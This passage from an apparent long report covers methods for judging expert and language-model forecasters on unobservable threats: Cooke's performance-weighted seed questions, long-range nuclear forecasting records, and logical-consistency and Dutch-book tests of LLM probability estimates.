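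An expert could score well on this by giving very wide ranges, so a second score measures how informative the ranges are. It is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole scale that an interval covers. The score is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the scale, and it rises as the ranges narrow.

The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight. The usual version also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. The answer to the target question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

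Two invented experts, Anna and Ben, estimate the percentage of crews that got through in each of ten drills. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every drill, and there is no cutoff. The true percentages are 24, 31, 38, 43, 47, 52, 58, 63, 71 and 88.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 50, 80 |
| True values in the four intervals | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 4, 1 |
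| Calibration score | 0.0018 | 0.68 |
| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.0021 | 0.155 |
| Weight | 1% | 99% |

Anna's ranges should have contained about nine of the ten values, but they contained only four. Her answers are five times as informative as Ben's, but his calibration score is nearly 400 times hers, so the port authority would get an estimate that is almost entirely Ben's.

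The result is also fragile. If two of the drills had come out at 41% instead of 38% and 59% instead of 63%, six values would have fallen inside Anna's ranges. Her calibration score would then have been 0.10 and her weight 43%, with no change in her judgement.

### Whether the weights help

The obvious alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two on 45 early studies, and performance weights did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison measured success by the performance-weighting method's own product of scores, and that it tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

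Colson and Cooke (2017) addressed the second objection in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting won in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. This time performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good.

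The weighted combination scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. On fresh questions it was about twice as informative as the equal-weight combination, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke regard that loss as small, because calibration scores routinely differ by factors of thousands within a panel. Someone planning a port's defences might weigh it differently, because a wide range that includes the disaster can be more useful than a narrow one that misses it, and the product of the two scores doesn't reflect how much harm a miss would do.

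Earlier critics found less of an advantage for performance weighting. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

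Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses split evenly. Weighted by how well they fit the tosses, the experts count equally, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second. The combined forecast rises to 68% heads and is then tested on the removed tail. Over all ten removals, the forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that the 50% forecast gave them.

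He is right about the bias, but it does not account for the whole loss. If the forecaster who had seen nine tosses had to predict a new toss of a fair coin, 68% would still be a worse forecast than 50%. Ten such forecasts would typically give the actual results about half the probability that ten 50% forecasts would. Weights based on a few questions partly reflect noise, as Anna's did.

The best evidence against the charge that Cooke was not an impartial judge of his own method is a study by Eggstaff and colleagues. They tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, which produced about 75 million predictions. The true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted median in 74% of those predictions. Cooke's method does not use this measure to set the weights.

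Even so, all these studies test only whether skill on some seed questions carries over to others. They don't test whether it carries over to the target because, as Colson and Cooke explain, people consult experts about things they can't observe, so they can seldom check the answers later. The research therefore supports using performance on seed questions to predict performance on others of the same kind, but predicting performance on the target still depends on how closely the analyst has matched the seed questions to it.

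Seed questions are more clearly useful for identifying bad assessors. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), a later paper on the same 33 applications, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, although all had been invited for their expertise.

The questions may also depend on one another, as ten drills held in the same storm would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts and 20 related seed questions. The ordinary calibration score penalised every expert too heavily, but correcting it gave weights that were no better and sometimes slightly worse. The uncorrected score could still be used to identify the worst experts. It would mislead a reader who has only one assessor, with no others to rank it against, and wants to know whether that assessor is calibrated.

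### Panels of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested a method related to Cooke's with language models as the experts. The models gave a probability for each option in multiple-choice exam questions. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds, and each model's weight was based on its logarithmic score on them.

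With three leading models on the harder of two exams, weighting raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. Most of the gain came from ignoring the weaker models, and a buyer who already knew which model was best would have gained no accuracy from the panel.

Another of their tests bears directly on the third premise. They added five artificial experts to three real models. The artificial experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Weighting all eight equally gave 67.4% accuracy on economics questions. Weights based on all subjects together raised that to 84.7%, and weights based only on economics seed questions raised it to 88.9%. A model that reasons well about shipping but badly about nerve agents would pose the same problem, and seed questions about shipping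 would make it look trustworthy.

Zheng and Zhang drew seeds and targets at random from the same exam, so they were bound to be similar. They warn that the weights may not carry over if the seeds don't reflect the target. The exams are also public, and a model that had memorised the answers would have earned a high weight on the seeds and then answered the targets correctly too.

### Forecasts over 25 years

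Testing whether forecasting skill holds over longer periods requires waiting for the outcomes, and old forecasts often can't be used instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many of them are too imprecise to score, and that others depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had a rare set of long-range forecasts that could be scored. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

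Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast better than generalists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they were not simply raising more alarms. They also beat a formula that had the unfair advantage of using the rate at which such changes would later occur. The specialists' error grew with the length of the forecast, from a Brier score of 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25.

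Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference well within chance, and error on these questions grew about two and a half times as fast as the forecast horizon lengthened. Both topics concerned international security, and many of the same people answered both sets of questions, so a reader in 1997 could easily have taken either topic as a fair proxy for the other.

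The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters who thought a risk was nearer to zero than to 10% had to write zero, and 65% of answers were zeros. The researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results show that some 25-year forecasts contain real knowledge, but we can't tell from them how many do.

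In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 cannot be checked yet, but their records as forecasters are now known, which makes this a pure case of the proxy argument.

| Average forecast of nuclear use within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
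| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The group with the better record gave lower odds than the other group for the first 25 years, but almost the same odds for the rest of the century. Knowing which group has the better record therefore does not narrow the long-range estimate.

The record on nuclear war also depends on whether a single event happened. The specialists scored better than the others because there was no nuclear war. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score on it would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the annual risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

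### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test the link between short-term accuracy and long-term judgement. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence. They answered questions about the next few years and about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025 when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, reports the first results.

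The correlations between accuracy on those 38 questions and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Comparing how well each side had forecast 2024 therefore would not have settled the argument between those who feared catastrophe by 2100 and those who did not.

Short-term forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging long-term risk. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of one person's skill, and rough measurement pushes any correlation towards zero. The questions were also poor at separating good forecasters from each other. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the typical individual was less accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Because such questions reward predicting no change,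 accuracy on them is doubtful evidence of who would foresee a catastrophe.

Both groups also expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, which the averages hid. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached it that July. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. It might be reasonable to judge the forecasts of AI risk by the AI questions alone, on which the experts did better, but very few of those have been resolved so far. More are due in 2030.

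### Early indicators

A forecaster can also choose short-term questions whose answers bear on the long-term one. An early indicator is a near-term event that should change the long-term probability if it happens or fails to happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find such indicators, but concedes that extending track records to long horizons remains an open problem.

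An indicator is informative if it is much more likely to occur when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose an assessor gives a state a 30% chance of having a working warhead by 2035 and considers three events that might happen by the end of 2027.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if there will be a warhead | Chance if there won't | Warhead forecast if it happens | Warhead forecast if it doesn't | Expected gain |
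|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find weapons-grade uranium | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% | 0.059 |
| The leader threatens a neighbour | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% | 0.003 |
| The state tests a warhead | 2% | 0% | 100% | 29.6% | 0.003 |

The last column shows how much learning whether the event occurred is expected to improve the Brier score of the 2035 forecast. The assessor calculates this by squaring the change in the forecast for each outcome and averaging the squares, weighted by each outcome's probability. The expected improvement is nearly twenty times as large for the uranium as for either of the others. The threat would make headlines but is likely in any case. A test would settle the matter, but it has only a 0.6% chance of happening by then, and the assessor would learn almost nothing from its absence.

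The assessor supplied all these figures. When 2027 ends, a scorer can check whether the 25% overall chance of finding uranium was reasonable, but not the jump from 30% to 72%, which is a claim about 2035. Historical cases help somewhat, since an analyst can count how many states that once enriched uranium to that level went on to build a bomb, but there are few of them. In the proliferation study, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status in 34 years.

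To choose between two assessors, a reader needs an event to which they assigned different probabilities beforehand. If one gives the warhead 40% and the other 5%, and both accept the table's figures for uranium, the first gives a 30% chance of finding uranium and the second 12.5%. Finding it would favour the first by 2.4 to 1, and not finding it would favour the second by 1.25 to 1. Neither result would settle the disagreement, and a state that knows what the inspectors are looking for may hide it.

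## Logical consistency between answers

Nobody can score a 30% forecast of a working warhead by 2035 until that year. But an assessor would contradict that forecast by also giving a 40% chance of a warhead by 2033, or an 80% chance of no warhead by 2035. An assessor's answers are consistent, or coherent, if the probabilities they give to logically related questions obey the laws of probability. Anyone can test this on the day of the forecast.

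### Five tests on threat forecasts

The simplest test uses an event and its negation. An assessor who gives a 15% chance that a boat will explode at one of the port's berths in 2027 must give an 85% chance that none will. The tester should ask the two questions separately, and in separate sessions if the assessor is a language model, because an assessor who sees both questions can make the answers add up to 100%.

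Events are exclusive if at most one of them can happen. The first attack on the port in 2027 may come by boat or by lorry, but not both, so the two probabilities must not add up to more than 100%. They may add up to less, since the attackers may use a drone or never come. The total must be exactly 100% only if the listed events cover every possibility, including no attack.

A third test compares the probabilities given for different deadlines. An attack by the end of June is also an attack by the end of December, so the probability for June can't be higher than the one for December. The same reasoning applies to size. An attack that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten, so the probability for at least 100 deaths can't be higher than the one for at least ten.

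A conjunction, such as "the group will try to attack and will get past the patrol", can't be more probable than either of its parts. If the assessor has also estimated the chance of success given an attempt, that figure times the chance of an attempt must equal the chance of both. With a 30% chance of an attempt and a one in three chance of getting past the patrol, the chance of a successful attack must be 10%. This test can be applied to the unobservable rate, which no outcome could check, but it only shows whether the three numbers are consistent, so an assessor who says 30%, one in two and 15% also passes.

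The fifth test concerns evidence that has not arrived yet. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the assessor would give once the evidence arrives, weighted by the chance of each result. In the warhead example, the assessor gave a 25% chance that inspectors would find weapons-grade uranium, which would raise the forecast to 72%. Finding none would lower it to 16%. The average is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 30%, which matches today's forecast. If finding none would lower the forecast only to 25%, today's forecast should be about 37%.

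This rule helps catch a tempting error in threat assessment, which is to treat finding uranium as proof that a weapons programme exists and finding none as proof that the state is good at hiding it. If either result would raise the forecast, the forecast is already too low. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same rule to test language models over time. A model's starting probability should not predict whether the model will later revise it upwards or downwards.

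### The bettor's guaranteed profit

Betting gives the five tests a common measure. Suppose an assessor treats each of its probabilities as a fair price, so that if it gives an event a 60% chance, it will buy or sell a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens. The assessor gives 60% to the first attack coming by boat and 60% to its coming by lorry. A bettor sells the assessor one ticket on each and collects $1.20. At most one ticket can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.20, without having to know anything about the port. A guaranteed profit like this is called arbitrage, and the set of bets is called a Dutch book.

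The deadline test works the same way. If the assessor gives a 20% chance of an attack by June and a 15% chance of one by December, the bettor sells a June ticket, buys a December ticket and keeps the five-cent difference. Whenever the bettor owes a dollar on the June ticket, the December ticket pays a dollar back.

Conditional probabilities need a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. Suppose the assessor gives 30% to an attempt and one in three to success if there is an attempt, but 15% to a successful attack instead of 10%. The bettor can then combine three bets, shown here with the gain or loss in cents:

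| Bet | No attempt | Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on a successful attack at 15 | +15.0 | +15.0 | −85.0 |
| Buy a ticket on success at 33.3, refunded if there is no attempt | 0 | −33.3 | +66.7 |
| Buy a third of a ticket on an attempt at 10 | −10.0 | +23.3 | +23.3 |
| Total | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The profit is the five percentage points by which the 15% was too high.

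These examples are instances of a general rule that Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states that the probabilities given to a finite set of events fit some probability distribution if and only if no set of bets against them guarantees a profit. An assessor is therefore exposed to a certain loss exactly when its probabilities are inconsistent. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster will lose a great deal of money, but no bettor could have been sure of it in advance.

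The bettor's profit measures how inconsistent someone's forecasts are only if the stakes are limited, because a bettor who has found a Dutch book can double the profit by doubling every bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one dollar. Against the two 60% forecasts, the bettor can then sell only half a ticket on each, which guarantees ten cents. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this capped profit always equals the distance to the nearest consistent forecasts, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Here both forecasts would have to move by ten points, from 60% to 50%.

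### From chess engines to forecasters

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. They first tested the chess engine Leela, which plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not affect who wins, yet in one position it changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. So an assessor can be excellent overall and still be badly wrong in some cases. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both since superseded, 380 forecasting questions in several versions. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 52.6%. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but does not show which,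 and passing does not prove that any answer is right.

For threats that nobody can observe, readers need to know whether the more consistent of two assessors is likely to be the more accurate one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using events whose outcomes were already known.

The researchers started from two sets of questions. The first contained 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that closed between May and August 2024. The second contained 1,000 of the questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The model also swapped people, places or companies in the questions so that fewer of the answers would be yes. All the events came after the tested models' training data.

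Software then built groups of related questions. For the negation test, it wrote the opposite of each question. For tests that involve two events, a language model rated how relevant the events in each possible pair were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant pairs for each test. This avoided absurd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A language model then removed groups whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. The forecasters answered every question separately. The ten tests included four of the five described above, all but the one for exclusive events, and one that compared differently worded versions of a question.

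The researchers' arbitrage measure uses an automated market that quotes the forecaster's probabilities as prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a forecaster who gives *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, it works out as

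*profit* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

If the forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and earns one cent whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also miss 100% by ten points, but the trader earns nearly six cents from them. This larger penalty near 0% suits threat assessment, because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of an attack usually matters more than the difference between 40% and 50%.

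A companion measure, called frequentist, allows for noise in another way. It compares the real answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happened. That forecaster's answers would be slightly inconsistent by chance alone. The measure is the number of standard deviations by which the inconsistency in the real answers exceeds this chance level.

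Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Developers have since replaced all of them. The table shows how strongly inconsistency on selected tests correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. The first figure in each pair uses the arbitrage measure of inconsistency, and the second uses the frequentist measure.

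| Test | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| The same with a third event | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Conjunction against its parts | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| One event implies another (June and December) | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| Event and negation | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
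| Today's probability against expected later ones | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

A positive figure means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. By the arbitrage measure, the two conditional tests tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. Their correlations by the frequentist measure were also at least 0.69, so luck is a less likely explanation. This is encouraging for threat assessment, where many estimates depend on a chain of conditions, such as the group trying, the boat getting through and the bomb exploding. The negation test, which is the easiest to run, was useless on the news questions.

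The correlations compare a small selection of forecasters, and part of the pattern may only reflect that better models are better at most things. To check this, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news, so exam results also predicted forecasting performance to some extent, though less well than the ten consistency tests combined. They had also excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, which made their case harder to prove, because forecasters who were both very bad and very inconsistent would have raised the correlations.

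They also released 3,000 tests built from 900 questions that close in or by 2028. They hope consistency will indicate accuracy on distant questions too, but nobody can confirm that for this set yet.

### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison in September 2026 with fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. It answered 14 logically related questions for each of 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were typically within 0.2 percentage points of a consistent set, while Mistral Small 3.2's were about 20 points away.

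The models' order by consistency closely matched their order by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the earlier finding with newer models and a different subject. But the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in consistency went with only a small difference in accuracy. Some of the models may also have had the share prices in their training data. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both consistent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation without being evidence of forecasting skill.

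The researchers ran all their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. When they put all 14 questions in one request, the inconsistency almost vanished, so the numbers in a threat assessment may add up only because the model wrote them together. Irrelevant remarks made the answers less consistent. The inconsistency rose significantly when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and it rose most when they mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An analyst who includes a hunch in the question may therefore get inconsistent numbers.

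Andrews and Sarkar also asked about share returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008 respectively. This shows that the test works on questions that don't have answers yet, but not that the ten-year forecasts were as accurate as the two-year ones.

Simple consistency tests no longer separate the best models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and on nested ones, such as a bitcoin price above $200,000 and one above $220,000. Less thorough systems still fail such tests. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what the variation between repeated requests would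 explain. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels that covered every possibility added up to 114%.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used a harder test that resembles intelligence work. In some of the problems, the model read reports on a claim from one to three sources and saw each source's past record. In separate sessions, it estimated the chance that the claim was true, the chance that a given source was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if that source was careful or careless. The last three kinds of estimate imply a value for the first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the direct estimate and the implied value, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gaps of the seven models.

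Potash built each problem to have a known correct probability. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error on clearly inconsistent answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on consistent ones. Potash acknowledges that part of this is arithmetic, because when two routes lead to different numbers, at least one number is wrong.

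For a reader with only one assessor, this result is more useful than a ranking of models because it shows which answers to re-examine. It does not show which of the two numbers to keep. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, the value implied by its detailed answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but for Haiku the implied value was typically further from the truth. If a model relies on a dishonest source for both the direct and the detailed answers, the two numbers will agree and both will be wrong. The problems also contained all the information the model needed, which is rarely the case when assessing a secret weapons programme.

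### Making forecasts consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, adjusting forecasts until they are consistent may be an easy way to improve them. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) recounts a mathematical guarantee that replacing an inconsistent set of forecasts with the nearest consistent one, measured by squared distance, improves the Brier score for the set as a whole, whatever happens.

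The nearest consistent pair to the two 60% forecasts for the port is 50% and 50%. If the first attack comes by boat, this adjustment lowers the total squared error from 0.52 (0.16 for the boat and 0.36 for the lorry) to 0.50 (0.25 each). If there is no attack, the total falls from 0.72 to 0.50. But in the first case the error on the boat forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so a port authority that asked only about boats would have been better off with the original answer.

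Experiments have found little or no gain from such adjustments alone. Paleka and colleagues built a program that generated related questions, found the trader's preferred prices and used those as its forecasts. With GPT-4o-mini, the program's forecasts became more consistent on the tests it adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large failures on the negation test fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, while those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

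Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They took questions from ForecastBench, the live test that compares models with superforecasters, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for each. GPT-5.1 with access to a search tool then forecast them all separately. The researchers compared several ways of reconciling its answers, by the change in the Brier score on the original questions and in the amount of inconsistency:

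| Method | Brier score | Complements and exclusive events | Nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model told to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

A minus sign means an improvement in every column. Of the two methods that removed all inconsistency, one had the smallest gain in accuracy and the other had a loss. The trained model's advantage depended on the reasoning. Its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when Yuan and colleagues supplied only the numbers. Conflicting forecasts seem useful mainly as a sign that the forecaster found different evidence or argued differently on two occasions, and the improvement comes from going back to that evidence. An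 editor who finds that a threat assessment's numbers don't add up should probably go back to the evidence too, instead of scaling the numbers down until they do.

The trained model learned partly from the outcomes of earlier questions, so it may have learned other things about forecasting. An agency would also need known outcomes to train such a model to assess threats, and it often lacks them.

### Inconsistent people

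People fail these tests too, often in a predictable direction. Li and colleagues summarize support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. It predicts that someone's estimates for an event and its negation will add up to about 100%, but estimates for three or more possibilities covering every case will add up to more than 100%. It also predicts that people give a higher probability to an event when the question lists the ways it could happen.

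An analyst who separately estimates the chances of an attack on a port by boat, lorry, drone and insider may arrive at a higher total than one who estimates the chance of "an attack", even though the port faces the same threat in both cases. Comparing the two totals would expose the effect and give an editor reason to distrust a long list of alarming possibilities, each with a modest probability.

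The guarantee about the nearest consistent set concerns only the numbers, so it applies to people as well as models. It doesn't imply that a consistent person is more accurate than an inconsistent one. Suppose exactly one of three suspects planted a bomb. One detective knows nothing and gives each suspect a one in three chance. Another gives them 80%, 20% and 14%, which add up to 114%. If the first suspect did it, the ignorant detective's squared errors add up to 0.67 and the inconsistent detective's to only 0.10, so choosing the consistent detective would mean choosing the less accurate one. Consistency is better evidence of who is more accurate when both people make informative forecasts, because then neither can pass the test just by giving every possibility the same probability.

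### What inconsistency proves about calibration

The correlations suggest that inconsistent assessors are often inaccurate, but these correlations are averages over particular models and questions. Kato asks what one can prove about calibration from the answers alone when nobody knows any of the outcomes.

Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. An assessor could pick a random number for each port, report it as the chance of an attack, and subtract it from 100% to get the chance of no attack. Its answers would pass every negation test, even though they were unrelated to the actual danger.

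An assessor's answers can be inconsistent with each other even when each set of answers is calibrated on its own. Suppose an assessor judges 200 ports. It gives the first 100 a 0% chance of an attack and the other 100 a 100% chance, but it gives all 200 a 50% chance of no attack. Each port's two answers are inconsistent because they do not add up to 100%. Yet if attackers strike all of the second 100 ports and none of the first, the answers about an attack are calibrated. The answers about no attack are calibrated too, because half of the 200 ports escape attack.

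To find out what inconsistency does prove, Kato looks for the outcomes that would make the assessor as well calibrated as the answers allow. The error that remains even then is a lower bound, because the real outcomes can't lead to a smaller one. Kato's main example adds two more kinds of answer to the two above. Here it is with 400 ports:

| Ports | Stated chance of attack | Stated chance of no attack | Sum | Attacks in a best case for the assessor |
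|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 150% | 100 |
| 100 | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 125% | 100 |

How much miscalibration this proves depends on how finely one sorts the answers before comparing them with the outcomes. If one compares only averages, the bound is 0, meaning that no miscalibration is proved, because the average chance of an attack and the average chance of no attack are both 50%, and 200 attacks would match both.

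Ordinary calibration groups answers by their stated value, as in a track record. In the best case, the 0% and 100% answers are exactly right, and so are the 200 answers of 50%. But all 100 ports given a 75% chance of escaping attack do escape, and none of the 100 given a 25% chance does. These 200 answers, out of 800, are each wrong by 25 points, so the average error is 6.25 points, or 1/16. Other outcomes don't lower it. If attackers hit 25 ports in the third row, the 75% answers become correct, but the average error is still 1/16 because 25 of the 200 ports that the assessor called completely safe have been attacked.

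The strictest comparison treats each row of the table separately, so both answers about a port must match what happened to that group of ports. In the first row the answers add up to 50%, so they must be wrong by at least 50 points between them, or 25 on average. The minimum average error is also 25 points in the second row, and it is 12.5 points in each of the third and fourth. Over the whole table, the average error is therefore at least 18.75 points, or 3/16.

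If an auditor measured how far each pair of answers was from adding up and reported the average as the assessor's calibration error, the figure would be 3/16, but the answers prove only that the error is at least 1/16 in the ordinary sense of calibration. The actual error could be larger than either figure, since these are minimum values. If the bound is zero, the auditor can conclude only that the answers do not rule out that the assessor is calibrated.

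The bound also applies to the answers as a group. If an assessor gives every port an 80% chance of an attack and an 80% chance of none, the average error must be at least 30 points, so at least one of the two sets of answers is wrong by that much. But the attack forecasts may be perfect and the no-attack forecasts terrible, or the other way round, so the bound can't establish how accurate the attack forecasts are on their own.

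In a preregistered study, Kato tested the bound on real systems. The study used a more cautious version because the exact bound can jump from zero to more than 25 points when the answers change by a tiny amount, and rounding the answers to whole percentages can return it to zero. Four systems, including Jev, assigned texts to four categories in one data set and fourteen in another. They estimated the chance that each text belonged to a category and, in a separate question, the chance that it didn't. All seven planned tests gave a positive lower bound on the calibration error, from 0.029 for Jev to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The eighth combination of system and data set had failed a preliminary check, so Kato collected no further data for it.

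In this case the correct categories were known, and the calibration errors estimated from them were always larger than the lower bounds. The bounds were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates, so the method detected much of the miscalibration without using any correct answers. But Kato's study concerned classification, in which each text has a category and thousands of similar texts are available. Depending on the system, it took between 170 and 1,580 texts for the bound to first rise above zero, and the method assumes that the texts are independent draws from the same source.

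A typical threat assessment contains too few judgements for that. But a language model could answer related questions about thousands of ports in an afternoon, and analysts could check its answers for consistency without waiting for attacks. A positive bound would then be a good reason to distrust the model's probabilities for ports of that kind as a group.

The auditor must also get the logic of the questions right. Kato shows that a perfectly calibrated system can fail if the auditor forgets one of the possible categories. This is an easy mistake to make with threats, because attackers look for methods that nobody has listed. If the auditor assumes that any attack must come by boat, lorry or drone, a system that assigns 10% to an insider attack will seem inconsistent, because its figures for the three methods will add up to less than its figure for an attack.

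## Repeatability and response to evidence

Consistency tests compare answers to different questions. An auditor can also ask the same question several times and change something in between. The estimate should move if the change is relevant to the danger and stay the same otherwise.

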